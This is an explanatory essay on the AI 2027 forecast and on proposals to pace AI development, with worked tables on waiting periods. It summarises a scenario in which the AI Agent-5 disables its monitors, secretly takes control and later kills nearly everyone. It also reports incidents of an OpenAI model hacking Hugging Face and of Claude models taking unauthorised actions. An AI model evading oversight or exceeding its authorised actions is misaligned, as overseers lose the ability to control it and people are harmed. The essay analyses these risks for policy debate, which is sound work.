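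In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. The AI designs a superintelligent successor, Agent-5, which serves the AI's goals and not people's. In December 2027, only officials and other powerful people can talk to Agent-5, while everyone else gets excellent new apps and a growing economy. The public gets Agent-5 around the middle of 2028. Many people then lose their jobs, but the government, advised by Agent-5, takes such good care of them that they don't mind. New medicines appear every week but still take a very long time to get past the regulator. Workers follow the AI's detailed instructions to build robot factories, which are making a million robots a month by the end of the year.

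In this scenario, the year would be very good for most people. Agent-5 has already disabled the systems meant to monitor it, but it doesn't need to hurry, and AI doesn't kill nearly everyone until 2030. Yudkowsky expected a catastrophe without any economic warning, but here a spectacular boom comes first and mostly makes people trust the AI more.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers shut down the disloyal AI and go back to a weaker one whose reasoning they can read. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending, and the President announces it in May. America and China avoid a war by signing a treaty that their AI systems negotiate. By October growth is "stratospheric" here too, and by the end of 2029 robots are common and there is fusion power and cures for many diseases. So the slowdown barely slows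 progress in the year after superintelligence. It does give people an AI that obeys them, although a small committee of executives and officials decides what it should do.

"Stratospheric" is vague for a forecast meant to be concrete. The forecast does include a speedup in growth of about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32-fold, over a few years. If the starting point is world growth of 3% a year, growth would reach about 95%, but the forecast doesn't specify how much of that increase comes in the first year.

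The robot figures are easier to check. The forecast estimates that 10% of America's car factories could be converted to make 100,000 robots a month. At that ratio, a million a month would take as much factory space as the whole American car industry. This is much faster than Binder's estimate that robot production would take a few years to reach tens of millions a year. Yet after a full year at a million a month, there would be only one new robot for every 300 workers in the world, so many people might not have come across one.

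### How the forecast has done so far

AI 2027 describes its account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. It forecast that by about the end of 2026, AI would be doubling the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, making AI as a whole improve about 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI's help. The real speedup at Anthropic may be similar, since a simple reading of METR's estimates puts it at about 1.6 times. The close match is partly luck, because METR was very unsure of its estimates and Google found no clear speedup.

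In other ways the story was too cautious. Its 2026 has no famous mathematical proofs, and its best AI is bad at unfamiliar video games, whereas GPT-6 Astra did very well in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar environments. The story was also too optimistic about safety. In its 2026, OpenBrain's models no longer cause serious incidents in everyday use, and the trouble starts a year later. In the real 2026, an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

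The AI 2027 forecasters have moved their dates back and forth. They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their medians had been somewhat later. If 2027 had a 20% chance and every later year had less, the median could fall in the 2030s. In July 2025 they moved their median for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," Kokotajlo wrote in a post quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The newspaper gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in recent articles about their revisions.

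The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give it up. After METR's report in November, the group shortened its timelines once more. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which he presents as lower than the group's own estimate.

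Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in about three months, so it would be a mistake to rely on any of these dates or plan around them.

However, even forecasters who started with very different views have shortened their timelines. Christiano, who argued for a smooth takeoff in 2018, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants AI labs to pause.

### AI as a normal technology

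*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known opposing account, came out in the same month as *AI 2027*. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, as in hospitals. A self-driving car, for example, can't learn from millions of journeys until it is safe enough for people to allow them.

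They also object to using superintelligence as a threshold. In their view, power matters, meaning the ability to change the world, and intelligence is only one source of it. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. People can use AI as another such tool and decide how much to let it control.

This objection points to the main disagreement between the two accounts, which is how quickly people will give AI the power to act. An AI without money, machines or permission to act can't change much in a year, however clever it is. In *AI 2027*, people hand over that power within months because the AI gives such good advice and they fear China. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be much slower and more careful. Companies already let AI agents run programs and use the internet, which suggests that people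 will sometimes hand over power quickly, but software companies' choices are a poor guide to what hospitals will do.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replied that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and eventually become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will be irrelevant. In a joint article in Asterisk Magazine in late 2025, the two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a strong form of AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. So Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades mainly describes a world without agreed superintelligence, though their points about hospitals and permission would still apply in the first year with it.

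Narayanan and Kapoor haven't described that year themselves, so the last column here is only what their original argument implies:

| After one year | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Far beyond the best humans | Far beyond the best humans | Impressive but uneven |
| Science | New medicines weekly, slow approval | New medicines weekly, faster approval | Limited by experiments |
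| Economy | Extremely fast growth | Extremely fast growth | Close to usual growth |
| Daily life | Many people out of work but well looked after | Much the same, with a treaty that ends the fear of war | Much as before, with better software |
| Danger | AI has secretly taken control | A few people control the AI | Accidents, misuse and concentrated power |

### Proposals to slow down

Both endings of *AI 2027* depend on a choice about whether to slow down, and by late 2026 the companies were discussing a similar one. In July, 1,224 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. They wanted the option to buy time later and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

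Anthropic paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the whole industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify.

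In September Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace itself. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. President Trump rejected the idea, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook", as the blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

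Amodei made more specific proposals on 30 November. He wants a law that makes companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, during which the new model may still do safety and security work. The company also postponed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

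### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because a fixed wait matters much more when progress is fast. At the fifty-fold speed in *AI 2027*, 60 days would bring eight years' worth of algorithmic progress, so a company restricted to a 60-day-old model would be using a very outdated one.

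Suppose that research speeds up in proportion to the capability of the AI doing it, and that companies may use only models that are at least 14 or 60 days old. The time AI takes to double in capability then changes like this:

| No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 375 days | 404 days |
| 37 days | 45 days | 68 days |
| 3.7 days | 10 days | 23 days |

A 60-day wait makes each doubling take only 11% longer in the top row, but about six times as long in the bottom row. The rule would therefore slow progress most where it would otherwise be fastest. If it stayed in force after people agreed that superintelligence existed, it could slow progress a lot in the following year.

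It would delay superintelligence less, because much of the progress needed to get there falls in the slower rows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

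Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the same waits would delay superintelligence itself by 126 and 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their result isn't an independent check. Even 126 days is only about a third of the shorter delay Amodei hoped for, and about as long as the delay in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

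These estimates may overstate the slowdown. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Somebody would also have to check that companies comply. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The post still argues that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

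### Limits on capability and on release

On the same day as Amodei, OpenAI's leaders suggested a different way to slow progress. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Capability would then rise in steps, and it might not rise at all in the year after agreed superintelligence. A lot would depend on how capability is measured. OpenAI suggested using how well a model predicts text, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that this misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game.

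The American government has already held back some AI releases. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis described the result as a licensing system in practice. Such limits do little to slow AI research, because companies can still use their unreleased models for it. They mostly slow the effects on the economy and daily life, and they could delay agreement that superintelligence exists.

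### Is a later date worth having?

Noah Smith has argued that AI will become superhuman in most fields within a few years even without an intelligence explosion. If so, slowing down would mostly delay that outcome, which people who favor slowing down can accept because they want the extra time. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Smith writes that a slower pace could conceivably allow time to improve alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) and security around biology laboratories.

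It is harder to say how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks the risks can be very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland thinks a slowdown would have to last many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would slow China a little too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from or steal.

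The group's own plan, *AI 2040*, would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios for *First look* (2026). America and China would each verify that the other was slowing down. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale because it needs so much cooperation, but also argues that today's AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if AI development stopped.

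A paused year would therefore still be eventful. If governments stopped AI development on the day people agreed that superintelligence existed, capability indices would stop rising, but companies and hospitals would spend the year learning to use a system far better than any they had used before.

The pause could come too late, however, if people waited for general agreement before deciding whether to slow down. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control, about six months before the public can use Agent-5.
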